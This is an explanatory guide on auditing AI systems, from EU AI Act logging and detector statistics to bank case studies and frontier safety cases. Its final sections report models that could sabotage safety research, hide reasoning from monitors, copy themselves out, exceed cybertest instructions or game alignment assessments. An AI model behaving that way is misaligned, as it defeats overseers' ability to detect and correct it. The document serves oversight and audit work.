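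Six months is also the minimum in the EU AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they functioned and identify risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months (activeMind.legal). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system (European Commission). Other laws, especially those on data protection, may change the period. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

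None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) enacted the delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025.

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The first date matters more to banks because, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope points out, AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk. The amended law does not cover most systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launched a credit model in November 2027 and made no significant changes to its design could therefore avoid the logging duties for years.

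The EU also plans technical standards that would help organisations show compliance. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, the one on quality management. For now, the auditor can best judge whether a log is adequate by checking it against the bank's own policy.

### Privacy

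Conversations with a bank contain many personal details, so data-protection law may limit what the bank keeps and who can read it. Many organisations mask their logs by using a program to replace names, balances and account numbers before storing the text.

Masking can destroy the evidence an auditor needs. If every balance becomes a row of asterisks, nobody can tell whether the assistant gave a customer their own balance or somebody else's. The bank could instead replace each detail with a code for the customer it belongs to. The auditor could then spot a reply to customer 4417 that contained a code for customer 9052, without seeing any balance.

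### What the alerts catch

Few organisations can read everything their AI systems do. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who thinks people can't realistically monitor AI agents without using more AI. Suppose the bank uses a detector, a program that reads every conversation and flags those that seem to contain harmful advice. It catches 60% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the assistant's true failure rate is exactly the tolerable 1 in 1,000, a month looks like this:

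| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 1,998 | 2,118 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 197,802 | 197,882 |
| Total | 200 | 199,800 | 200,000 |

Only about 6% of the alerts flag conversations that are actually harmful. This is because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many more false alerts than correct ones. Another 80 harmful conversations trigger no alert.

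To look for missed harm, staff might read 500 unflagged conversations at random. The chance that they find at least one of the 80 harmful ones is 1 − (1 − 80/197,882)^500, or 18%. They would have to read about 7,400 to raise that chance to 95%.

The bank's auditors would do better to start with the conversations most likely to be harmful. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most valuable data for safety evaluation. Suppose a similar tool ranked the unflagged conversations and put half of the missed harm in the top tenth. Reading 500 conversations chosen at random from that tenth would give a 64% chance of finding at least one harmful one. But the bank would still need a random sample from the rest to estimate how much harm the detector misses overall.

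### Correcting the flag rate

The formula that corrects for a judge's errors, *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), also works for a detector. Here *p* is the true rate, *r* is the share of conversations flagged, *s* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. For the bank, *p* = (1.059% − 1%) / (60% − 1%) = 0.1%.

In reality, the bank has to estimate *s* and *f* from conversations that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include that uncertainty. In the bank's notation, the standard error is approximately

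SE = √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)

where *n* is the number of conversations the detector read, *m*₀ the number of labelled harmless ones and *m*₁ the number of labelled harmful ones.

Suppose the bank labelled 1,000 harmless conversations and 50 harmful ones. The standard error would be 0.53 percentage points, more than five times the estimate. The true rate could be from zero to about 1%, which would be about 2,000 harmful conversations a month. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. More labelling would help, but even if the bank knew *s* and *f* exactly, chance variation in the number of false alerts would leave a range of roughly 50 to 350 harmful conversations. The bank therefore can't use one month's alerts to show that it stayed below 200.

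Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, identifies two more problems. The correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the top line. The catch and false-alarm rates may also depend on which model's answers the detector reads. When Fiedler had one language model mark two others on biology questions, the equivalent of *s* − *f* was 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. In one comparison, applying one model's correction to both gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A bank should therefore measure its detector's rates again whenever the vendor updates the assistant's model.

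### Few alerts and planted test cases

Suppose the vendor's update makes the assistant's mistakes more fluent and harder to spot, so the detector now catches only 30% of them. The update also doubles the number of harmful conversations to 400. The detector flags 120 of those and 1,996 harmless ones, so the managers' dashboard shows 2,116 alerts, two fewer than before the update.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's written reasoning often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. If the monitor caught only half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour, correct flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol. OpenAI's other tests also favoured Astra, so some of the improvement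 is probably real, but an auditor can't tell how much from the flags alone.

A bank can tell these explanations apart by mixing conversations it knows contain harmful advice with the month's real ones and counting how many of those planted conversations the detector flags. If the detector flags 60 out of 100, its catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If it flags only 30, a month with few flags is weak evidence that harmful advice was rare.

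Testing the detector on conversations it has flagged before will make it look too good, so the bank should take cases from complaints and random checks, and include mistakes by the current model. The people who adjust the detector shouldn't see the cases in advance. The bank also has to label the cases in a separate file so that it can remove them from its own harm figures.

OpenAI used known cases in this way before it restored limited access to a model that had misbehaved. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI replayed scenarios in which the model had shown unwanted behaviour, and that the updated safeguards detected significantly more of it. An auditor would ask how many cases OpenAI replayed and whether engineers had used the same ones to improve the safeguards. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of harm the bank already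 knows about.

### Did anyone act on the alerts?

An alert protects a customer only if somebody responds to it. The auditor can pick 25 alerts and trace each to the person who handled it, the decision and any correction. If an alert turned out to be a real problem, the log should show that the bank contacted the customer, repaid any loss and dealt with the cause.

The time between the alert and the response matters too. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents rates the severity of a problem within 30 minutes. That would be too late to stop an improper refund, but early enough to correct advice before most customers acted on it. OpenAI warns developers that an action may be complete before its monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action. A "blocked" status in the bank's log therefore does not prove that no money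 was paid out.

Human review is itself a control, and the log can show how well it works. At three minutes each, September's 2,118 alerts would take about 106 hours to review. If one employee closed 400 of them in one hour, they spent an average of nine seconds on each.

Time per case is also useful when staff approve the assistant's draft emails. Most people need around 40 seconds to read a 150-word draft, so a typical approval time of six seconds means that staff are not reading the drafts. A long approval time is weaker evidence of careful review, because the employee may have left the draft open while away.

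To interpret an override rate, an auditor needs to know how many of the drafts were wrong. If staff change 0.5% of the drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the staff may be inattentive. If experts then reread a random sample of the original drafts and find that 5% were wrong, staff must have let through at least nine in ten of the wrong ones.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, is one likely cause. In flight-simulator experiments, people with an automated warning system missed problems that it failed to report, although most people without one noticed them. Reviewers who see seventeen false alerts for every real one may instead start dismissing alerts without reading them. The bank can measure both habits by planting wrong drafts and harmful conversations in the reviewers' queues.

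Article 26 of the AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who verified the results. Any bank could record its reviewers' names in the same way, so the auditor could see whether one person approved everything.

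The detector's misses and the reviewers' misses add up. The detector flags 120 of September's 200 harmful conversations. If reviewers recognise 70% of those as harmful, the bank acts on 84 of the 200 and does nothing about the other 116. Its managers could still truthfully tell the board that staff had closed every alert within a day.

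## Weighing the evidence and writing the opinion

An auditor usually receives benchmark scores, red-team reports and monitoring logs together, and they may support different conclusions. The bank's assistant might score 97% on the bank's own questions, while testers get it to issue two improper refunds and the log contains few alerts. The auditor must decide how much each result adds to the others.

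### What each kind of evidence covers

| | Benchmark score | Red-team report | Monitoring log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it bears on | How often the assistant gets a defined kind of question wrong | Whether someone who tries can cause a particular harm | What the assistant did with customers, and whether controls operated |
| Who produces it | The vendor, the bank's validators or an outside laboratory | Testers whom the bank or vendor chose | The bank's own systems, sometimes the vendor's |
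| Uses it covers | The questions in the test | The scenarios and channels in the testers' instructions | All logged use, but only after launch |
| Can someone repeat it? | Yes, with the same questions, version and settings | Known attacks, yes; the search for new ones, only roughly | No, but a second person can reread the records |
| How fast it goes stale | With any change to the model, instructions or documents | With the same changes, and as attackers invent new methods | Each month's log describes only that month |
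| How it typically misleads | A high score on questions unlike the customers' | A clean report after a weak attempt | Few alerts because the detector misses harm |

A bank can't make up for a missing kind of evidence by collecting more of another. Testing ten thousand more fee questions would not reveal that a patient fraudster can get a refund, and a year of red-teaming would not show how often ordinary customers are given the wrong fee. The log covers both customers and fraudsters, but it starts at launch, so a bank that relied on it alone would find faults only after exposing customers to them.

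### How much a pass is worth

Suppose the auditor is 70% sure that the assistant is safe, meaning that it meets the claim under test. It then passes a test that safe systems pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(safe | pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 79%

The pass adds only nine points because most unsafe systems would have passed too. The table also shows results for a more sceptical auditor, who starts at 30%.

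| Result | Starting from 70% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One pass on the weak test | 79% | 40% |
| Passes on two independent weak tests | 85% | 52% |
| Passes on two weak tests with the same blind spot | 79% | 40% |
| One pass on a strong test, which unsafe systems pass only 5% of the time | 98% | 89% |
| One failure on the weak test | 23% | 5% |

Passing one strong test is better evidence of safety than passing two weak ones. Matching it would take seven passes on independent weak tests, and a safe assistant would pass all seven only 70% of the time. The two auditors also nearly agree after the strong test, but remain 39 points apart after the weak one.

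A failure can be much stronger evidence than a pass. On the weak test, unsafe systems fail eight times as often as safe ones. If an assistant passes one such test and fails another, the first auditor's confidence that it is safe falls from 70% to 32%. A reader told only that it "passed one of two tests" would not see this drop.

To estimate how often unsafe systems pass the test, the bank could have engineers make ten faulty versions of the assistant, for instance with last year's fee schedule or without the price-checking program, and run the test on each. If six pass, the test is weak. If none passes, the true pass rate for such faults could still be as high as 26%, because ten is a small sample. At that rate, a pass would raise the first auditor's belief to 90%, not 98%.

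These probabilities are partly guesses, so an auditor shouldn't print "98% safe" in a report. The arithmetic is more useful during planning, when the auditor can use it to judge whether another test could change the conclusion enough to be worth the money.

### Shared blind spots

Multiplying the effects of two tests is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that an unsafe system that passes one is no more likely than other unsafe systems to pass the other. If 80% of the unsafe systems that pass the first weak test also pass the second, two passes would raise the 70% belief to 81%, not the 85% calculated by assuming independence.

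Different kinds of evidence can also miss the same error. A bank might use one language model to grade the benchmark, decide which attacks succeeded and flag conversations in the log. If that model treats "free on weekdays" and "free except on weekdays" as equivalent, all three checks will miss answers that confuse the two, and the results will still look reassuring.

For each piece of evidence, the auditor can note who wrote the questions, which answer key and judge the testers used, and which version they tested. Results that share most of these should count as little more than one result. The auditor can also ask the validators to describe a fault that would pass every test in the file. If they can describe one easily, the next test should check for it.

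The auditor should reach a separate conclusion on each claim rather than average the results, because good privacy controls don't make fee advice more accurate. Doubts also add up across claims, so if the auditor is 95% sure of each of four claims, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%.

### What published audits have found

Public audit offices have begun to publish audits of government AI, and many of the failures they describe could happen in a bank. One of the most detailed audits is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Part of it covers AI scribes, which are programs that listen to medical consultations and write the notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 vendors of these systems.

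Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine added made-up information, such as a finding of "no masses". The test revealed serious faults, though two recordings would have been too few to show that an AI scribe was safe.

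The faults had little effect on the approvals. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 available points, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159. No criterion at this stage had a minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls and still reached 407 points, above the pass mark of 371.

Supply Ontario also relied heavily on vendors' own statements. Vendors produced the notes offline and signed a declaration that they had not edited them. The Auditor General points out that they could have processed the recordings several times. If a scribe writes an acceptable note in one run out of five, a vendor that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one acceptable note to submit. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside audit report or certificate for security. When a vendor supplied a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked whether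 it was on time and whether it noted exceptions, but not whether it covered the expected controls for AI risks.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy and security more weight, arguing that the existing balance was appropriate. The minimum scores matter more than the weights, because if a scribe must reach a certain accuracy to be approved, its vendor can't offset wrong prescriptions with points for having an office in Toronto.

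The same audit found a ministry relying on the vendor's tests for a face recognition service that verifies people's identity. In its 2022 report, the vendor called its test group of 214 people "too small", and the ministry did not challenge this. If a demographic group made up a tenth of those people and the system worked for all 21 of them, it could still fail for up to 13% of that group in the wider population. The vendor's two reports were also nearly three years old or older when the audit ended in November 2025, so an auditor would have to ask whether they applied to the current software.

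How an organisation classifies an AI system can determine whether anyone tests it. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found that staff were using two general chat tools to draft clinical notes and summarise patient care. Department leaders compared the tools to search engines and did not class them as high-impact. They did class a dedicated AI scribe with similar functions as high-impact, so it needed testing before use and human oversight. The department also had no way to tag notes that AI had written, so it could not readily look for patterns in their errors. The inspector general sent a memorandum about the risk to patients in January 2026, five months before the full report. A bank's auditor who finds a serious leak should also report it before the final report is ready.

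Other audits found problems with the inventory. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that all ten agencies examined in New South Wales keep an AI register, but only four record the AI they have formally assessed. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

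Enforcement can be weak too. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate. So an employer's clean enforcement record is poor evidence that its hiring tool is fair. The US Federal Trade Commission was stricter in 2023, when it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters without testing its accuracy or asking vendors whether they had tested it. The settlement barred the company for five years from using the technology for surveillance.

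A threshold someone set after seeing the results is harder to spot because the finished file looks complete. The auditor can compare the date the bank approved its tolerable rate with the date of the first results. If a rate of 1 in 800 first appears in the policy two days after a test supported exactly that rate, the test has not shown that the assistant met a standard.

### When the evidence falls short

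The auditor has several ways to report that the evidence does not fully support a claim.

| Form | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified opinion | The evidence supports most of the claim, and the auditor can name the exception | Controls over the assistant's advice are effective, except on foreign transfers |
| Scope limitation | Something stopped the auditor from examining evidence | The vendor will not release its red-team report |
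| Control deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or not working | Nobody repeated the tests after an update |
| Recommendation not to deploy | The possible harm is serious and no practical condition would reduce it enough | Testers can make the assistant pay out any amount |

The auditor should report a control deficiency if the bank never ran a test, and a scope limitation if the bank ran the test but won't hand over the results. A scope limitation leaves open whether the control works, so a manager who knows it doesn't work may prefer to withhold the results.

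"Qualified opinion" is an external auditor's term. The IIA's December 2025 guide, *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, has similar wording for internal auditors, who may call processes effective except for certain areas. If a scope limitation prevents any conclusion, the auditor must disclose which of the IIA's Standards the engagement did not meet, why, and how this affects the results.

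The guide describes a rating scale of satisfactory, needs improvement and unsatisfactory, and requires the audit department to define each rating in advance. One serious finding can outweigh many minor ones. Under the guide, one high-priority finding and two medium ones should lead to a rating of "unsatisfactory" or at best "needs improvement".

An internal auditor can recommend against deployment but cannot enforce the recommendation. If management launches anyway and the head of internal audit thinks the risk exceeds what the bank has agreed to accept, the Standards require them to discuss it with senior management and then, if that fails, with the board, which decides what to do about the risk.

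### The opinion on the chat assistant

Suppose the bank's auditor finishes work on 30 November 2026, having split management's general safety claim into four claims that the evidence could contradict.

| Claim | Evidence received | Gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 conversation in 1,000 contains wrong advice that would cost the customer money | 2,995 random September conversations, none marked harmful; 485 of 500 test questions right | Readers recognised only 80 of 100 planted harmful conversations; 3,600 of 200,000 sessions are missing from the log | Not supported |
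| Customers see only their own details | Database records for all 200,000 sessions; 240 hours of red-teaming without a leak | None significant | Supported |
| No customer can get more than $50 in improper refunds | A $51 request refused; two successful attacks, both fixed and retested | The auditor's test account got $50 three times in a day | Not supported |
| Staff find and correct most harmful advice | All 2,118 September alerts closed within a day | Of 100 planted harmful conversations, the detector flagged 60 and reviewers recognised 42 | Not supported |

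The evidence comes close to supporting the first claim. If the readers catch 80% of harmful conversations, finding none in a sample of 2,995 supports an upper limit of about 1 in 800, or 250 harmful conversations a month instead of 200.

The test questions reveal a weakness that the sample could easily miss. Twelve of the 15 wrong answers were about foreign transfers, which had only 40 test questions. Foreign transfers make up 0.2% of real conversations, so the sample probably included about six of them, and finding no errors among them would not be surprising. If customers get wrong answers as often as the testers did, 120 conversations a month are affected. If all those errors cost customers money, they would make up more than half of the 200 harmful conversations the bank tolerates.

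The privacy evidence is much stronger because it doesn't rely on a sample. The assistant can get customers' details from only one database, which keeps its own access records. The auditor used a program to compare every request in September with the customer who had logged in and found no mismatches. The records also cover the sessions missing from the chat log. If the assistant had been looking up other customers' details, the auditor would almost certainly have found it with this check.

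The auditor's test of refunds found a flaw that the red team had missed. The red team had recorded the most money each successful attack obtained, but nobody had added up repeated refunds to the same customer. Management switched off the refund tool the day the auditor reported the flaw.

The opinion could read:

> Internal audit's conclusion is **needs improvement**. The bank's evidence does not yet justify the claim that the chat assistant is safe enough to answer retail customers without staff reading each reply. Controls that keep customers' details private are effective. Testing of the assistant's advice is partly effective. It supports a rate of harmful wrong advice of about 1 in 800 logged conversations, but not the 1 in 1,000 that the board approved. Refund limits and the review of alerts are not effective. Internal audit provides reasonable assurance on these conclusions for the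 version in use from 1 September to 30 November 2026. Some of the work relied on samples and may have missed deficiencies. The conclusion on advice does not cover the 3,600 September sessions missing from the log. All conclusions expire when the vendor replaces the model on 31 January 2027.

The auditor attaches four conditions to continued use:

- The refund tool stays off until a limit on each customer's total refunds has passed a test.
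- Staff answer all questions about foreign transfers until the assistant passes a new set of questions on them.
- A second person checks every alert that a reviewer dismisses, until reviewers recognise at least 90% of the planted cases they see.
- By 15 January 2027, validators run the full test set on the replacement model and read at least 4,300 replayed customer conversations without finding a harmful one.

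The last figure is high enough to support 1 in 1,000 even if readers catch only 70% of harmful conversations, a rate slightly below the range that 80 out of 100 suggests. The bank may choose a larger sample that allows a few failures, as long as it decides before anyone starts reading.

Management may instead ask the board to accept a rate of 1 in 800. The board can agree, but the minutes should record this as a decision to tolerate up to 250 harmful conversations a month, not as a successful test.

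Different evidence would have changed the opinion. With 4,300 clean conversations and a complete log, the auditor could have supported the first claim, with an exception for foreign transfers. If management had left the refund tool on, the rating would have been "unsatisfactory". A single confirmed leak of another customer's balance would have led the auditor to recommend taking the assistant out of service until the bank fixed the cause.

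### Do auditors have the skills?

Critics can object that few internal auditors know enough about language models to reach such conclusions. An auditor who can't tell a strong test from a weak one may count passes on five weak tests as strong support.

The published audits suggest that much of the work requires careful reading more than machine learning expertise. The Auditor General of Ontario found the errors in the scribes' notes by reading the evaluators' comments, and the problem with the 214 people by reading the vendor's report. The objection is stronger for questions such as whether two tests miss the same problems, or whether a planted set of conversations resembles the harm that real customers experience.

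The usual reply is that auditors can hire specialists. Under the IIA's older guide on model risk, auditors should have general competence in the subject but need not be experts. If the department as a whole lacks a skill, its head must arrange training or bring in an outside specialist. The guide suggests checking the specialist's qualifications and whether others in the field accept their methods, then testing their work by recalculating results or asking another expert. The head of internal audit remains responsible for the conclusion.

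But an auditor needs some skill to judge a specialist, and many of the people who know language models best work for companies that sell the models or charge to test them. The auditor can partly address this by giving the specialist one of the bank's deliberately faulty versions without saying what is wrong with it. A specialist who finds the fault has shown some competence, regardless of their certificates.

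Some audit offices, including the Australian National Audit Office, start with governance while they build the skills for more technical audits. Mallesons' *AI governance in government* reports that of 56 Australian government bodies that used AI in 2023–24, 36 had governance policies for it and only 15 had assurance policies. The audit office found that the country's tax office, which had 43 models in use, had only "partly effective arrangements" for AI, according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*. That finding is useful evidence of how the tax office manages AI, but it doesn't measure how often any of the models is wrong.

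If a bank's internal audit department can't get the skills in time, it should tell the board. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, advises the head of internal audit in *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) to raise such a gap with the audit committee and "not quietly absorb it". The auditor could still give an opinion on the refund limit and the handling of alerts, and report a scope limitation on the accuracy of the assistant's advice.

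## Testing a frontier safety case as an auditor would

The bank's auditor could look for harmful advice in September's conversations. But frontier developers make claims about much worse harms, such as a model secretly sabotaging AI safety research, and most of these harms have never happened. To justify their claims, some developers now write safety cases or similar documents.

A safety case links a claim to evidence through a written argument. The bank's refund limit shows why the argument should be in writing. The refused $51 request was sound evidence, but the managers wrongly assumed that a limit on each refund also limited each customer's total. If they had written that assumption down, a reader could have spotted the error without running a test.

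### Origins in hazardous industries

Britain's nuclear industry developed safety cases after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted them after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators of British offshore installations have had to submit a safety case to a regulator since 1992, and a similar rule for rail companies followed in 1994. The operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, because a general checklist could miss hazards that only one platform has.

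A safety case can also become paperwork. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems, which did most of the work on the safety case, left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The independent adviser signed the work off without reading the reports.

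The Haddon-Cave review recommended keeping safety cases but making them short and easy to understand, involving the people who operate the system, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. An auditor can check an AI developer's safety case for the same faults by asking which hazards were still open at sign-off and whether its writers could have reached any other conclusion.

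### The arguments a developer can make

Two papers shaped how AI developers use the method. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out four components: a safety objective, the arguments, the evidence and the scope within which the case holds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) classifies the arguments. The table gives the three types that apply to current models, with examples from the bank.

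| Argument | What the developer must show | Example at the bank | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the harm, even if it tries | An assistant with no payment tool cannot send money | A more capable model, or a new tool |
| Safeguards | Something outside the model would prevent the harm | A separate program limits refunds | Someone, or the model, finds a way round |
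| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm but will not | An assistant that could hide its mistakes reports them | The model behaves differently outside tests |

Clymer and colleagues also described a fourth, for much more powerful systems, in which people defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

An inability argument is the easiest to audit because the auditor can test what the model can do without knowing what it tends to do. This works only if the model performs as well as it can in the test. A trustworthiness argument needs evidence about behaviour in situations that nobody has observed, including those in which the model could misbehave without being caught.

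Developers have since put these ideas into practice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) rated its evidence as strong against harms that would need long, reliable, undetected work, and weaker against harms from a single action. A model that makes frequent mistakes would probably fail at a six-month plot but might manage one damaging command. Anthropic later moved to regular risk reports that cover several models at once.

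### Measuring confidence in the argument

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to work out how confident a reader should be in a safety case. They took an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks and applied Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons a step might be wrong. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, although trying to do so could improve the safety case.

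If a safety case needs eight independent claims and a reader is 95% sure of each, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95^8, or 66%. But an auditor can't simply multiply the probabilities of the claims in every case. Some claims back each other up, so the conclusion may survive if one fails. Others share an assumption, so they may all fail at once.

To make the estimates more repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts using the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise their estimates. A second auditor could rerun such a panel and get similar numbers, but the numbers could still be wrong because the models may all overlook the same thing.

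### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic published its second regular *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" covers the danger that a model with wide access inside an organisation uses that access to cause catastrophic harm on its own initiative. Anthropic rated this risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's summary, points out that the rating was previously "very low".

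Anthropic considers eight routes to such harm. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine it. It could help a future misaligned model by hiding flaws in code or tampering with training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also interfere with another AI developer's research or a government's decisions.

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic treats expected harm as a product:

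expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

"Known" misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive (appearing across many situations) or context-dependent (appearing only in particular ones).

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
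| Unknown and pervasive | Severe cases are very unlikely (Claim 3) | Only somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | The expected harm from severe cases is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The argument's last two claims are that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient (Claim 7) and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low (Claim 8).

Much of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. One example is planning something harmful without leaving signs in the written reasoning. As evidence, Anthropic cites tests in which the models were poor at reasoning invisibly, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. If Claim 1 is true, the absence of visible plotting is good evidence that there is none, but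 if it is false, the models could be plotting and hiding it well.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a shared assumption like this can matter. Suppose three layers of checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, in which case each layer misses it half the time, and that each layer otherwise misses it 5.6% of the time. Each layer still fails about 10% of the time overall, but the chance that all three fail rises to

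0.10 × 0.5³ + 0.90 × 0.056³ = 1.3%

That is about 13 times higher, but someone who tested each layer separately would see no difference. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

### The claim under audit tests

An auditor can start with the parts that a testable claim needs.

| Part | Anthropic's version | What an auditor might object |
|---|---|---|
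| Harm | Catastrophic harm from "misaligned computations" | Misalignment need not be observable, so two reviewers could not count it |
| Population | Mainly Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model for internal use only | Little: the scope is clear |
| Tolerable rate | "Low" | A rating is not a rate |
| Confidence | "Very unlikely", "somewhat likely" and similar phrases | Readers may take the same phrase to mean different probabilities |
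| Expiry | The report covers the position on 15 July 2026 | Anthropic released Opus 5 after that date |

The definition of harm is the hardest to repair. Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for its models. Judging computations is sensible because a model could be scheming while its answers look harmless, but fully understanding them may require tools that do not yet exist. The bank could define harmful advice by comparing a reply with its fee schedule, but Anthropic has no such reference.

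*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts several of the report's claims but rejects Claim 7. Anthropic prepared its defences with the eight routes in mind, so showing that they work against those eight reveals little about a route nobody listed. Mowshowitz compares this to testing a model on questions its developers have already seen. The Nimrod's safety case was also prepared using a list of hazards, and it missed the most important dangers.

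Mowshowitz also praises Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing a lot, some of it alarming. The report lists its own limitations, including that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. It also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model. One concern in that review is that training may have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment itself. The criticism is useful, but a review by the system under assessment cannot count as effective challenge.

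Some relevant evidence came too late for the report. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published the risk report ten days later without reviewing the records of that test. It published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October. An auditor who knew of the incident in August would have left the conclusion on known misalignment open, or at least qualified it.

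### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, reviewed the misalignment section in October. The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public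 evidence suggested.

An auditor can agree with a conclusion and still reject the evidence for it. For example, an auditor might believe that an untested chat assistant is safe but reject the evidence offered for its safety. If Anthropic's methods would have produced a rating of "low" whether or not the models were dangerous, the rating should hardly change anyone's mind.

METR had reached a similar verdict earlier, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerned the February 2026 report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low but found that the report had not adequately supported that conclusion. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Those employees knew the models well, but the PCAOB's caution against relying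 only on what a company's staff say applies here too.

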